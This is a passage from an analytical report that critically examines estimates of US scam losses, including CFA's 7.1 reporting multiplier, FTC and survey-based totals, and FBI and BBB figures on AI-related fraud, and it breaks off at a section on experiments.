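CFA's choice is near the middle of this list, so $148.2 billion isn't a minimum even by CFA's own method. In March, CFA tested two other reporting rates and found that the 2024 loss would be about $83 billion if 20% of victims reported and $166 billion if 10% did. The lower figure uses a multiplier of 5, which is more than twice the multiplier calculated from the survey's dollar figures.

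All the rates in the table count victims or cases, so they don't resolve the objection about dollars, however closely they agree. CFA has better evidence from abroad. According to CFA, Australia's consumer regulator found that its Scamwatch service captured less than 13% of the money people lost to scams, which gives a multiplier of about eight. Canada's national fraud centre captured less than a fifth. Both figures measure dollars, and they make a multiplier of at least 5 more plausible. However, the Australian comparison includes losses that banks and payment platforms had recorded, so some of the losses missing from Scamwatch had been reported elsewhere.

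### How the Federal Trade Commission makes its estimates

The FTC also estimates unreported losses, but it uses a reporting rate that depends on how much people lost. Its method, explained in a report to Congress on fraud against older adults (FTC, 2025), relies on a study by the economist Devesh Raval. He took the names of affected customers from the records of nine FTC cases and looked for them in the agency's complaint database, so the study doesn't depend on people remembering whether they complained. The share of customers who had complained was 2.0% in cases where the average loss was under $1,000 and 6.7% in cases where it was over $1,000. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more.

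For its high estimate, the FTC applies the 6.7% reporting rate to every loss of $1,000 or more. For its low estimate, it assumes that everyone who lost $10,000 or more filed a report.

| Size of loss | Reported, 2024 | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) | $7.7 billion (2.0% reported) |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion (6.7%) | $11.8 billion (6.7%) |
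| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | about $176 billion (6.7%) | $11.8 billion (100%) |
| All losses | about $12.7 billion | $195.9 billion | $31.3 billion |

The entire difference between the two totals comes from the third row, losses of $10,000 or more. These losses made up 93% of the reported money, but Raval's cases provide no direct evidence of how often people report them. The FTC calls its low estimate very conservative, and it must be too low, because some people with large losses don't report them. The high estimate assumes that someone who lost a $200,000 retirement fund is no more likely to report it than someone who lost $2,000.

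The implied multipliers are about 2.5 and 15. CFA's 7.1 falls between them, and it would be right for the FTC's data if victims reported about 17% of the money they lost in amounts of $10,000 or more. If they reported half of that money, the multiplier would be 3.4. Debating this share is more useful than comparing surveys of people who lost $100, because the share is what researchers need to measure.

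CFA cites an FTC estimate of $137.4 billion for 2022 to support its own total. Reported losses that year were $9 billion, so the estimate implies that people reported less than 7% of their losses. That rate is close to the assumption behind the FTC's high estimate, and CFA gives no low estimate for the same year.

For people aged 60 and over, the FTC's range for 2024 was $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. CFA points out that its own method turns the $2.4 billion they reported to the FTC into about $17 billion, which is inside the range, though near the bottom. (Dividing $81.5 billion by $2.4 billion would suggest a multiplier of 34, but the FTC didn't start from $2.4 billion. Its percentages imply a base of about $5.3 billion, which includes some IC3 complaints and a share of the losses from people who gave no age.)

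The FTC published a newer edition on October 19, 2026. Older adults reported losing $3 billion in 2025, and the high estimate rose to $119.5 billion, according to Rijo's *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (2026). News reports differ on the low estimate, which is $13.5 billion in Novak's *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (2026) and $13.3 billion in Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026).

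Novak quotes the FTC's warning that underreporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not well understood". People who lost $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of the money that older adults reported losing in 2025, according to Inland News Today, up from 68% in the previous edition of the FTC's report.

### What the multiplier does to Wisconsin's figures

Wisconsin's estimate of $1.4 billion is the state's $194.2 million in reported losses multiplied by 7.1, so most of it comes from the multiplier. The household figures below are rounded down, as CFA's are.

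| Dollar reporting rate | Multiplier | Wisconsin's loss, 2025 | Per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (reported losses only) | 1 | $194 million | $76 |
| 45% (the survey's share of money) | 2.23 | $433 million | $170 |
| 20% | 5 | $971 million | $383 |
| 14% (CFA) | 7.1 | $1.38 billion | $543 |
| 10% | 10 | $1.94 billion | $766 |

Public News Service's statement that the average household lost more than $500 is therefore true only if the multiplier is about 6.5 or higher.

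Using the same multiplier for every state also assumes that the same share of losses is reported in each. CFA calls this a necessary simplification and concedes that fraud awareness, police resources and reporting habits may vary. If people in Wisconsin report scams more readily than other Americans, a national multiplier overstates the state's losses. The mix of scams in each state could also matter, because reporting rates in the survey varied widely between kinds of fraud.

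The national average of $1,009 per household depends on the multiplier in the same way. With a multiplier of 2.23, the losses in the state table come to $317 per household, and with a multiplier of 10 they come to $1,421. With the multiplier kept at 7.1, using the headline total instead of the state table would raise the average only to $1,116.

The growth rate, by contrast, is the same for any constant multiplier, because the multiplier cancels out when one year's losses are divided by the other's. Wisconsin's estimated losses rise by 14.3% whether the multiplier is 2.23 or 10. This holds only if the reporting rate stayed the same, which CFA assumes by using one survey from 2017 for both years. If the rate had instead risen from 14% in 2024 to 16% in 2025, Wisconsin's estimated loss would be $1.21 billion in both years, and the national increase would shrink from 25.8% to about 10%. If the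 rate had fallen to 12%, Wisconsin's losses would have grown by a third.

Even an annual BJS survey might not detect a change of two percentage points, since its standard error for a single year is 1.64 points. Reporting can also change for ordinary reasons. The FTC cites a 2024 study by the economists Grosz and Raval, who found that consumers filed substantially more reports after the agency made its reporting website easier to use.

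## Surveys that ask people directly what they lost

In these surveys, researchers ask a random sample of adults what they lost to scams, then scale the average up to the whole population. The sample includes people who never told the FBI or the police, so the estimate doesn't need a multiplier to account for victims who don't report. Surveys have errors too, but these are mostly different from the errors in complaint records, so surveys are a useful check on the Consumer Federation of America's total.

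Excluding one survey of doubtful quality, recent survey totals range from about $43 billion to $100 billion a year. All are below CFA's estimate of $125.6 billion for scams alone, partly because the figures cover different things.

### Gallup's estimate of $68 billion

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) is the survey closest in timing to CFA's estimate. The polling company published it on June 30, 2026 with the Stop Scams Alliance, the non-profit that commissioned it. The funders, listed in Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), include JPMorganChase, AT&T and Meta, which CFA is suing. But Gallup published its main questions and its arithmetic, so outsiders can check the estimate.

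Gallup surveyed 5,173 adults from a panel it recruits mainly by dialling random phone numbers. It ran the survey online and by post between January 8 and February 18, 2026. It told respondents to count a scam only if someone had been deceived into losing money, and to leave out identity theft, fraudulent card charges and card skimming unless someone had tricked them personally. It then asked whether, during 2025, they or anyone in their household had been "deceived by a scammer into losing money or providing access to a financial account". People who said yes described only the household's costliest scam of the year, saying who the victim was and how much that person lost before getting anything back.

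About 6% of adults had lost money themselves, and another 4% lived with someone who had. The margin of error for the whole sample is 1.6 percentage points either way. For the national total, Gallup used only the losses that respondents had suffered themselves:

5.8% of adults × 267,241,508 adults × $4,371 average loss = about $68 billion

(Gallup gives the number of victims as 15.1 million, although 5.8% of that population is 15.5 million. The difference hardly affects the total.)

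Gallup describes $68 billion as a minimum because the figure leaves out second scams in the same household, scams on children and teenagers, and anything respondents forgot or did not mention. It does include money that victims later recovered, though in two-thirds of cases they recovered nothing.

The average loss is much less certain than the number of victims. Ash (2026) reported for Gallup, in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*, that the median loss was $500 and that 56% of the scams cost $500 or less. A few losses in the tens of thousands pulled the average, based on only about 300 people, up to $4,371. Gallup repeatedly resampled its survey answers and got a 95% range of $2,055 to $7,725 for the average. Its range for the national total is $33 billion to $114 billion.

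### How one large loss moves a national total

In a sample of 5,000, each respondent represents about 53,400 American adults. If one respondent reported losing $500,000, that answer would add $26.7 billion to the national estimate, raising Gallup's $68 billion to about $95 billion.

A survey can also miss such losses completely. Suppose 10,000 Americans lost $500,000 each in a year, or $5 billion in total. A sample of 5,000 would have roughly a one in six chance of including any of them. About five surveys in six would therefore miss the entire $5 billion, and the rest would overstate it by more than $20 billion. So a typical survey probably understates the largest losses.

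This is a serious weakness for measuring scams, because a small number of cases account for so much of the money lost. Investment scams, the costliest type in IC3's records, drew only about 73,000 complaints in 2025. Even if all the complainants were American adults, Gallup could expect only one or two of them in its sample.

For *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026), the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, surveyed 12,934 adults online in October 2025, each representing about 20,500 people on average. One respondent reported losing $5 million, which could have been a typing error or a real loss. At an average weight, that answer alone would have added $102 billion, more than the Federal Reserve's estimate for the entire country. The Federal Reserve left this person out of its tables on the size of losses, and almost certainly out of the national total too.

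### What the Federal Reserve found

In the Federal Reserve's survey, 8% of adults had experienced financial fraud that didn't involve a credit card, and 65% of those had lost money. That works out to 5.2% of adults, close to Gallup's 5.8%. Both surveys found a median loss of $500, and the top quarter of losses began at about $1,800 in one and $2,000 in the other.

Even so, the Federal Reserve put the total at $100 billion, almost 50% more than Gallup did. Typical losses in the two surveys were similar, so most of the gap must come from the top quarter of losses, where both surveys had few respondents. Victims recovered $44 billion, leaving a net loss of $56 billion.

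The Federal Reserve's definition is also wider than Gallup's. It includes money that criminals took from an account without deceiving anyone, and 41% of the cases involved a debit card. Respondents described only their most recent fraud, so earlier ones in the same year are missing.

Comparison with the previous year's survey gives a mixed picture of growth. Larrimore, Lloro and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2024*, put losses from this kind of fraud at $63 billion, while Banking Exchange's *More Than One in Five Americans Fell Victim to Financial Fraud* gives $84 billion from the same survey. The larger figure is presumably before recoveries and the smaller one after. If so, losses before recoveries rose by 19% in 2025, while losses after recoveries fell by 11%. The share of adults affected stayed at 8%. These figures don't confirm the 25.8% growth in CFA's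 estimate, but a few large reported losses could easily hide or create an increase of that size.

The survey agrees more closely with the complaint records on age. Victims aged 60 and over had a median loss of $800, and one in ten lost $15,000 or more. Victims under 45 had a median loss of $400, and one in ten lost $3,000 or more.

### What people count as a scam

Survey estimates differ far more on the number of victims than on the amount of money lost, largely because the surveys ask about different things. *Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (Gottfried, Park and Anderson, 2025) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 9,397 adults in April 2025. It found that 73% of adults had experienced at least one of six kinds of online scam or attack, and 32% had experienced one in the past year. The most common kind was hackers making fraudulent charges on a credit or debit card, which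 often costs the cardholder nothing in the end.

In the survey, 21% said they had ever lost money because of an online scam or attack, but 36% had bought something online that was counterfeit or never arrived and hadn't got a refund. So at least 15% of adults had lost money on such a purchase but answered no when Gottfried and colleagues asked about losing money to a scam. Many of them probably thought of the loss as bad luck with a seller.

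A survey that names such purchases will therefore find more victims than one that asks about scams in general, as Gallup did. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 168 April 2025 Internet Topline* (2025) reports that 10% of adults had paid for something in the past 12 months that never came and wasn't refunded, nearly twice Gallup's rate for all scams. Most of these losses are probably small, so they should affect the number of victims much more than the total dollars lost.

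Survey results are closer when people are asked about losing money over a lifetime. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,133 adults in February 2026, with a margin of error of 4 points. It asked whether anyone had ever scammed them through calls, messages, emails or online advertisements, and 17% said they had given away money, compared with 21% in Pew's survey and 24% in Gallup's. Victims in the AP-NORC survey got money back more often, with half recovering at least some of it, though only 193 people answered that question.

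A survey can use the word "victim" even more loosely. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *State of Scams in the United States of America* (2025) reports that 70% of American adults fell victim to scams. In the press release for the same survey, Iris Powered by Generali's *Scams Total $64 Billion in Losses and Impact 7 in 10 Americans* (2025), 77% had encountered a scam. Few encounters end in a loss, so most of those "victims" can't have lost money. The Aspen Institute's *A Pervasive Threat* (2025) counts 87.5 million people, a third of all adults, who experienced a scam in a year, and at least $42.7 billion in unrefunded losses. That is an average of less than $500 per person.

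### Memory and embarrassment

People often remember an event as more recent than it was. Someone who lost money in November 2024 may report it as a 2025 loss, which makes the 2025 total too high. Gallup reduced this risk by naming exact dates and asking soon after the year ended. People also forget losses, especially small ones, which makes the total too low.

Shame also lowers the count. In its March report, the Consumer Federation of America quotes researchers at the Stanford Center on Longevity, who found that many survey participants under-report being victims, with error rates as high as 78%. Gallup's figures may reflect this. The average loss was $4,371 when respondents described their own scams but $5,578 when Gallup added scams on other people in the household, so the average for those other people must have been around $7,000. Respondents may have played down their own losses, or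 they may hear about a relative's loss only when it is large. With so few cases, the difference could also be chance.

Survey answers, like complaints, can include profits that a scammer only promised. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Measuring What Matters* cites this problem, embarrassment and poor memory as reasons for changing the organisation's survey questions in 2026. Respondents now choose a range for their loss and then enter the exact amount, and those with larger losses have to confirm both answers. The organisation discards contradictory answers. It also removes losses greater than a year's household income unless the person went into debt or gave a convincing explanation. That rule removes invented losses, but it could also remove the genuine loss of a retiree with a small pension who lost a lifetime's savings.

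The new method seems to have had a large effect. In the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025), 23% of adults across 42 markets had lost money in the past year, compared with 9% in 2026. Scams are unlikely to have fallen by more than half in a year, so the new method probably explains most of the drop. The Alliance's *Scams Surge Across the U.S* (2026) describes the 2026 survey of 3,110 Americans, in which 9% had lost money or personal data. That is much closer to Gallup's result than the previous year's 70%.

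The organisation made its estimate of US losses in 2025 before the change. It surveyed 2,500 adults and arrived at a total of $64.8 billion, according to *America Under Siege*, a Behind the Scams podcast episode about the findings. This is close to Gallup's $68 billion, but the agreement is weak evidence because the two surveys asked different questions about different periods, and a few different respondents could have changed either total by tens of billions.

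### The survey that seems to confirm CFA's figure

In the IPX1031 survey that the Consumer Federation of America (CFA) cited in March, 30% of Americans had been scammed in the past year and lost an average of $1,600. For 267 million adults, that comes to $128 billion, close to CFA's estimate of $119 billion for 2024.

The 30% figure is the weak point. IPX1031's *American Fraud and Identity Theft Statistics 2024* (2024) describes a survey of 1,000 people in August 2024 but gives no margin of error and doesn't explain how the company chose them. Their average age was 39, which is young for a sample of adults. CFA's table of sources calls it a nationally representative survey of 2,500 adults, apparently confusing it with the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's survey. Respondents most often mentioned credit card scams and identity theft, which Gallup largely excluded.

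The results are also hard to reconcile with each other. IPX1031 found that 38% of people had ever been scammed and that 62% of those had lost money, so about 24% of people had ever lost money to a scam. The 30% scammed in the past year must therefore include people who lost nothing. If the $1,600 is an average for those who did lose money, multiplying it by 30% of adults makes the total too high. The figures also imply that nearly four-fifths of everyone who had ever been scammed was scammed in the previous 12 months, which is odd. Misremembered dates could explain some of that.

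IPX1031's *Fraud in America* (2025) repeated the survey with 1,002 people in September 2025. The share scammed in the past year was almost the same, at 28%, but the average loss had dropped to $730. The table shows how changing either number affects the national total.

| Share of adults | Average loss | National total |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (IPX1031, 2024) | $1,600 (IPX1031, 2024) | $128 billion |
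| 28% (IPX1031, 2025) | $730 (IPX1031, 2025) | $55 billion |
| 5.8% (Gallup) | $1,600 (IPX1031, 2024) | $25 billion |
| 5.8% (Gallup) | $4,371 (Gallup) | $68 billion |
| 30% (IPX1031, 2024) | $4,371 (Gallup) | $350 billion |

Using Gallup's share of victims reduces the $128 billion to $25 billion. Using IPX1031's own newer figures instead reduces the $128 billion by more than half, even though losses reported to the FBI and the FTC rose by about a quarter over the same period. The match with CFA's estimate is best treated as a coincidence.

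### Comparing the surveys with CFA's $125.6 billion

| Source | Period | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2025 | Respondents' own losses in their household's costliest scam | $68 billion (range $33–114 billion) |
| Federal Reserve | Year to October 2025 | Latest fraud not involving a credit card | $100 billion before recoveries, $56 billion after |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance | 12 months before its 2025 survey | Scams | $64.8 billion |
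| Aspen Institute | One year, mainly 2024 | Scams, after refunds | at least $42.7 billion |
| CFA | 2025 | Reported online scam losses, including companies', times 7.1 | $125.6 billion |

CFA's figure of $125.6 billion is above the top of Gallup's range, but the two estimates don't cover the same victims. About $22 billion of CFA's figure is business email compromise, which mostly hits companies, and Gallup asked only about people and their households. Subtracting that leaves about $104 billion. Complainants in other countries account for up to another $11 billion, although some of that comes from crimes other than scams or is already in the $22 billion. The comparable figure is therefore between $93 billion and $104 billion, which is well above Gallup's estimate of $68 billion but inside its range.

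Other differences are harder to quantify. Gallup included scams that took place entirely by phone or post, so its figure for online scams alone would be lower and the gap wider. Including second scams and scams on children would narrow the gap.

The comparison also gives a rough multiplier that doesn't depend on the 2017 crime survey. Excluding business email compromise and complaints from abroad, victims reported about $13 billion in scam losses to IC3 in 2025. Gallup's estimate of $68 billion is about five times that, and its range corresponds to multipliers of roughly 2.5 to 9. CFA's multiplier of 7.1 is possible, but a lower one fits this evidence better. As in the 2017 survey, victims with larger losses were more likely to report them. Gallup found that federal authorities received reports of 20% of scams costing $2,000 or more but only 3% of those costing under $125.

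None of these surveys can test the $1.4 billion estimate for Wisconsin. The state has less than 2% of the country's population, so a national sample the size of Gallup's would include about 90 people from Wisconsin, only about five of whom would have lost money to a scam.

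## How much of the reported loss is linked to AI

Complaints that mention AI accounted for $893 million, or 4.3%, of the $20.9 billion that victims told the FBI they lost in 2025. This is the main official figure behind the claim that AI is driving scam losses up. It is based on what victims wrote in their complaints, so the share of losses in which scammers used AI could be much larger or much smaller.

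### What the FBI counted

The count is new. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), no earlier IC3 annual report had a separate section on AI. The FBI labels a complaint AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", without requiring evidence that the scammer used AI.

In 2025, 22,364 complaints had the label, 2.2% of the total, with losses of $893,346,472.

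| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of this type | AI-related loss | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support scams | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
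| Personal data breaches | 1,204 | 1.8% | $18.8 million | 1.4% |
| Employment scams | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Phishing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

(The last row also includes smaller crime types and 8,868 complaints that the FBI's breakdown doesn't assign to any type.)

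The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the $20,699 average for all complaints. Investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI, make up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Among complaints with a listed crime type, this difference explains about 70% of the gap in average losses, so the gap doesn't mean that AI doubles the loss from a scam.

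Whether AI-related complaints involve larger average losses depends on the type of crime. AI-related investment complaints averaged $145,000 in losses, compared with $118,500 for all investment complaints. But AI-related tech support complaints averaged $33,900, about a quarter less than the average for all tech support complaints, and the difference was similar for romance scams.

Investment scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses. Scams in which someone imitates a relative in distress, sometimes with a cloned voice, cost victims just over $5 million. Most of the AI-related losses also involved cryptocurrency, although the FBI gives different totals for the overlap, $659 million in the AI section of its report and $742 million in the cryptocurrency section.

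People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints and reported losing $352 million. That is 39% of AI-related losses, slightly more than this group's 37% share of all reported losses. AI was mentioned in 1.6% of this group's complaints, compared with 2.7% of complaints from people aged 17 or younger. Older victims may encounter AI less often, or they may be less likely to recognise or mention it. The youngest group's 355 AI-related complaints involved losses of $126,391.

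### CFA's $6.3 billion is not an addition

The Consumer Federation of America (CFA) multiplied the $893 million by its usual 7.1 to get $6.3 billion. The complaints that mention AI were already in the national total, so CFA's July press release was wrong to say that AI-enabled fraud had "added" this amount to it. Taking "added" literally would give a total of $154.5 billion instead of $148.2 billion. CFA's updated report gives the same two AI figures without the word "added".

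The multiplier also doesn't account for people who complained but didn't know the scammer had used AI, and CFA has no estimate of how many there were.

The FBI has no AI figures for 2024, so nobody can calculate how fast AI-related losses grew. Even if those losses had been zero in 2024, the $893 million reported for 2025 would explain only about a fifth of that year's increase in total reported losses, and losses in all other complaints would still have grown by 20%. AI could have driven most of the increase only if most victims of AI-related scams did not mention AI in their complaints.

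### AI that victims don't notice

Complaints may well understate how often scammers use AI. A company that pays a false invoice after receiving a convincing email usually can't know whether a person or a chatbot wrote the email. The FBI lists such emails among the uses of AI in business email compromise, but only 135 of 24,768 complaints about that crime mention AI.

Only 0.4% of phishing complaints mention AI. *The AI Deception Machine* (Winters, 2026), testimony submitted to the Senate's aging committee on July 27, 2026, cites a Columbia University finding that AI now generates half of all spam emails. Not all spam is phishing, and phishing can also come by text or phone, but the gap is so wide that many people who received AI-written messages probably didn't mention AI in their complaints.

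The FBI warned in a July 2026 notice that AI-generated content is "often difficult to identify". It described fake videos of a senior FBI leader urging victims to file complaints on a website that imitates IC3's. The fake site asks for contact details, the type of scam and the estimated loss, then issues a reference number. Victims who use it could believe they have reported their loss to the FBI when they have not.

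In its annual report, the FBI makes a weaker argument for an undercount. It notes that only $632 million of the more than $8 billion in investment losses was AI-related, and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. This follows only if scammers used AI in a large share of the other cases, and the gap would be the same if they rarely used it.

Trade publications have made stronger claims than the FBI, which describes the losses as having a "reported AI-nexus", a label whose definition doesn't require any confirmation. SecureWorld called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* described complaints that mention AI as scams driven by it, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* called the $632 million "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud.

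### Complaints that mention AI when no scammer used it

The total for losses labelled as AI-related is a minimum only if all of them really involved AI, which is doubtful. Some victims only guess that AI was involved, and under the FBI's definition a guess is enough. For example, someone who lost money after a fluent phone call or a polished email may write that it must have been AI. People may also mention AI more often as they hear more about AI scams, even if scammers' methods stay the same.

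A bigger problem is that scammers often pretend to sell AI. Winters told the committee that scammers use AI "buzz terms" to attract investors, usually by claiming that an AI system will trade cryptocurrency for them at a large profit. Such a scam doesn't require AI, only a website showing invented gains. A victim's complaint would naturally mention the AI product, so IC3 would label the complaint AI-related.

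The FBI's section on AI doesn't discuss this possibility or separate investment scams that used AI from those that only advertised it. Investment scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses. Excluding them all leaves $261 million, or 1.3% of all reported losses. If scammers used AI in every investment scam, including those whose victims didn't mention it, the share would be about 43%. Both assumptions are extreme, but the complaint data are compatible with almost any share in between.

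AI also didn't cause every loss that involved it. Some people who sent money to a scammer with an AI-written script would still have sent it if a person had written the script. Complaints can't show how many, but controlled experiments on AI-written scams can help estimate the number.

### Forty-four reports in Wisconsin

The FBI's state tables don't separate out AI-related complaints. If those complaints made up the same share of losses in Wisconsin as they did nationally, 4.3%, they would account for about $8 million of the $194 million that people in the state reported losing in 2025.

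The Wisconsin Better Business Bureau (BBB), which collects scam reports, released state figures on August 10, 2026. According to WisBusiness' *Better Business Bureau* (2026), scam reports mentioning AI rose by 238% from January–July 2025 to the same months of 2026, while all scam reports rose by 132%. The average loss in reports mentioning AI rose from $778 to $5,587. In the release's headline, the BBB said that "AI-powered scams" were driving higher losses.

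The 238% increase is from 13 reports to 44, or from 1.1% to 1.6% of all reports to the BBB. If the share had stayed the same, there would have been about 30 such reports in 2026. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a difference of that size roughly a quarter of the time.

The average losses are even less reliable. Only 4 of the 13 reports mentioning AI in 2025 and 24 of the 44 in 2026 involved a loss. A single loss of $118,000 makes up 88% of the 2026 total, and without it the average is about $700, below the 2025 average. The 2025 average also depends on one person, who lost $3,000, while the other three lost about $112 combined. The median loss rose from $46 to $106, but the four losses in 2025 are too few for a useful comparison.

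The $118,000 case is an example of AI as bait. Scammers on social media persuaded someone to invest in what looked like an AI trading platform. The account showed impressive returns, and a small withdrawal worked, so the victim moved more than $100,000 from a retirement account and lost it. The BBB's description doesn't indicate that the scammers used AI themselves.

Most of the other losses were small and ordinary. Seventeen of the 24 people had bought something online, presumably often from a shop that seemed real. The BBB's list of ways scammers use AI includes chatbots that stop customers from reaching a person. "Dishonest businesses" use these too, so some of the 44 reports may be about bad customer service. The BBB presents itself as a guide to businesses people can trust, so its warnings about scams also advertise that service. Its table does give the number of cases, so readers can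 easily see that its headline is weak.

### Losses grew fastest before chatbots

If AI were the main reason for rising losses, growth should have sped up after scammers got access to it. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first chatbot of its kind to reach a mass audience, in late November 2022.

| Year | Losses reported to IC3 | Increase | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | $2.7 billion | 64% |
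| 2022 | $10.3 billion | $3.4 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | $2.2 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | $4.1 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | $4.3 billion | 26% |

Losses grew by an average of 57% a year from 2020 to 2022 and 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. The later rate was also lower than the one from 2015 to 2020, when losses grew by roughly 32% a year from the about $1 billion that IC3 recorded in 2015.

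Winters told the Senate committee that losses had "absolutely exploded" since generative AI became commercially available, which he dated to the end of 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. But losses grew by 29% a year in the two years after that date, down from 44% a year in the three years before it. CFA's July report correctly says that annual losses have tripled since 2021, but they also tripled between 2020 and 2023, a period one year shorter.

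The FTC's figures show a similar pattern. Losses reported to the FTC rose by nearly 430% from 2020 to 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review, which implies losses of about $3.0 billion in 2020. They tripled to $9 billion by 2022, then grew by another 77% over the next three years. These figures only partly confirm the pattern because the two agencies' records overlap.

Losses had more than doubled before chatbots were in wide use, so chatbots can't have started the rise, but AI could still have had a smaller effect. The pandemic pushed more of people's lives online in 2020 and 2021, and the cryptocurrency boom gave scammers a new product to sell. As those effects faded, growth might have slowed much more than it did if scammers hadn't had AI. Percentage growth also tends to fall as the total gets larger, and in dollars the two biggest increases came in 2024 and 2025. The slow growth of 2023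 and the faster growth afterwards would fit scammers needing a year or so to adopt the new tools, but would also fit many other explanations, including a change in how many victims report.

Winters compares AI to kerosene on a fire that was already burning, and says it isn't the sole cause. He adds that the scams now growing are ones that AI makes easy, such as impersonation, investment, tech support and romance scams. Losses to government impersonation doubled from $394 million in 2023 to $798 million in 2025, but complaints mentioning AI account for only $7 million of the 2025 figure.

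Other crime types fit his argument less well. Business email compromise depends on convincing written English, which chatbots produce easily, yet reported losses from it rose by only 3% between 2023 and 2025, while losses overall rose by two-thirds. Losses from impersonation scams reported to the FTC reached $3.5 billion in 2025. Winters says they have nearly tripled since 2020, but the FTC's total grew more than fivefold over the same period. A scam's suitability for AI is therefore a poor guide to how fast its losses have grown, though better checks by banks and employers could have held down losses from these two types despite AI.

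Winters has an interest in how much of the loss is attributed to AI. In his testimony, he asks Congress to act on AI, and on the day he submitted it, CFA published a complaint against Speechify, a company it accuses of facilitating voice-cloning scams.

### Tracing scammers' payments for AI tools

Scammers' payments offer a way to measure their use of AI without relying on victims to notice it. Many cryptocurrency transfers are visible on a blockchain, a public ledger. Chainalysis, a company that traces these transfers, looked for known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency, according to Investment Executive. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* lists face-swapping software, deepfake technology and language models among these tools.

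According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*, scam operations with a visible link to an AI vendor took in $3.2 million on average, compared with $719,000 for the rest. They also received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others.

The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* offers an explanation based on labour. A romance or investment scam used to need a trained person to talk to each victim for weeks in the victim's language, which limited how many victims a group could handle at once. AI removes much of that limit. The article concludes that AI-linked groups both reach more people and persuade more of them. The number of transfers is consistent with the first claim, but the figures don't establish the second. AI-linked groups took in 4.5 times the revenue from nine times as many daily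 transfers, so each transfer brought in about half as much, assuming the two kinds of operation ran for similar lengths of time.

The comparison also can't show that AI caused the higher revenue. A large, well-run operation might earn more than a small one even without AI, and it has more money to spend on software and more staff to use it. Chainalysis' *2026 Crypto Crime Report Introduction* (2026) describes crypto crime as increasingly professional, with specialist networks that launder money as a service. The operations that buy AI tools may just be the more professional ones. Comparing the same operations before and after they bought AI tools would be a much better test.

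Some scammers who use AI must also be misclassified as having no AI link, because those who write messages with a free chatbot, or pay for one with a stolen card, leave no payment on a blockchain. An average per operation also doesn't show how much money AI-linked scams took in total, which depends on the number of operations as well.

Another Chainalysis figure casts some doubt on the idea that AI mainly lets scammers reach more people. The average loss rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025, according to Investment Executive, while total crypto fraud grew 17%, according to a PYMNTS headline. If both figures cover the same payments, the number of payments fell by about two-thirds. The larger average loss could reflect better persuasion, richer targets or a change in which scams Chainalysis identified.

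Chainalysis sells tracing and fraud-prevention software, including an AI product, to police forces, financial institutions and cryptocurrency exchanges, so it benefits from alarm about AI scams. In January testimony to the Senate's aging committee, Burns Koven (2026) cited the company's work on AI-powered scams and argued that blockchain intelligence should be "foundational" to how the government understands fraud. The transfers are public, but outsiders can't easily check which wallets the company has assigned to scammers or AI vendors.

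*AI Tools Increasingly Being Leveraged To Enable Crypto Crime* (Faridi, 2026) reports that TRM Labs, which sells similar services, gives the use of AI in crypto crime a score of 54 out of 100, up from about 28 in 2024. The company calls this level "emerging". The score measures how widely criminals have adopted AI, not how much money they make with it, so its near doubling doesn't mean that losses from AI scams have doubled.

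AI companies see scammers' work more directly, and some publish reports on accounts they have closed for misuse. An account's history can show that someone used a chatbot to write romance messages or translate an investment pitch, which no victim could know. But AI companies can't see the losses, because victims pay through banks or cryptocurrency exchanges. The companies also can't see scammers who run downloaded models on their own computers. They have more reason to publicise the accounts they caught than to estimate how many they missed, so their reports are better evidence of how scammers use AI than of how much money scammers take with it.

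## Experiments on whether AI makes scams work better

Complaints can't show what a victim would have done if the scammer had not used AI. Experiments can give better evidence of this, because researchers test AI and human persuaders on similar people under the same conditions and compare the results.

AI could increase losses by making messages more convincing, by making victims cheaper to reach, or by letting scammers work in more languages and at all hours. Nearly all the experiments measure how convincing AI is. Some researchers also recorded time and cost, but none compared languages or working hours. This is a serious gap because a scammer can profit from AI that is less convincing than a person if it is cheap enough.

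### Phishing emails

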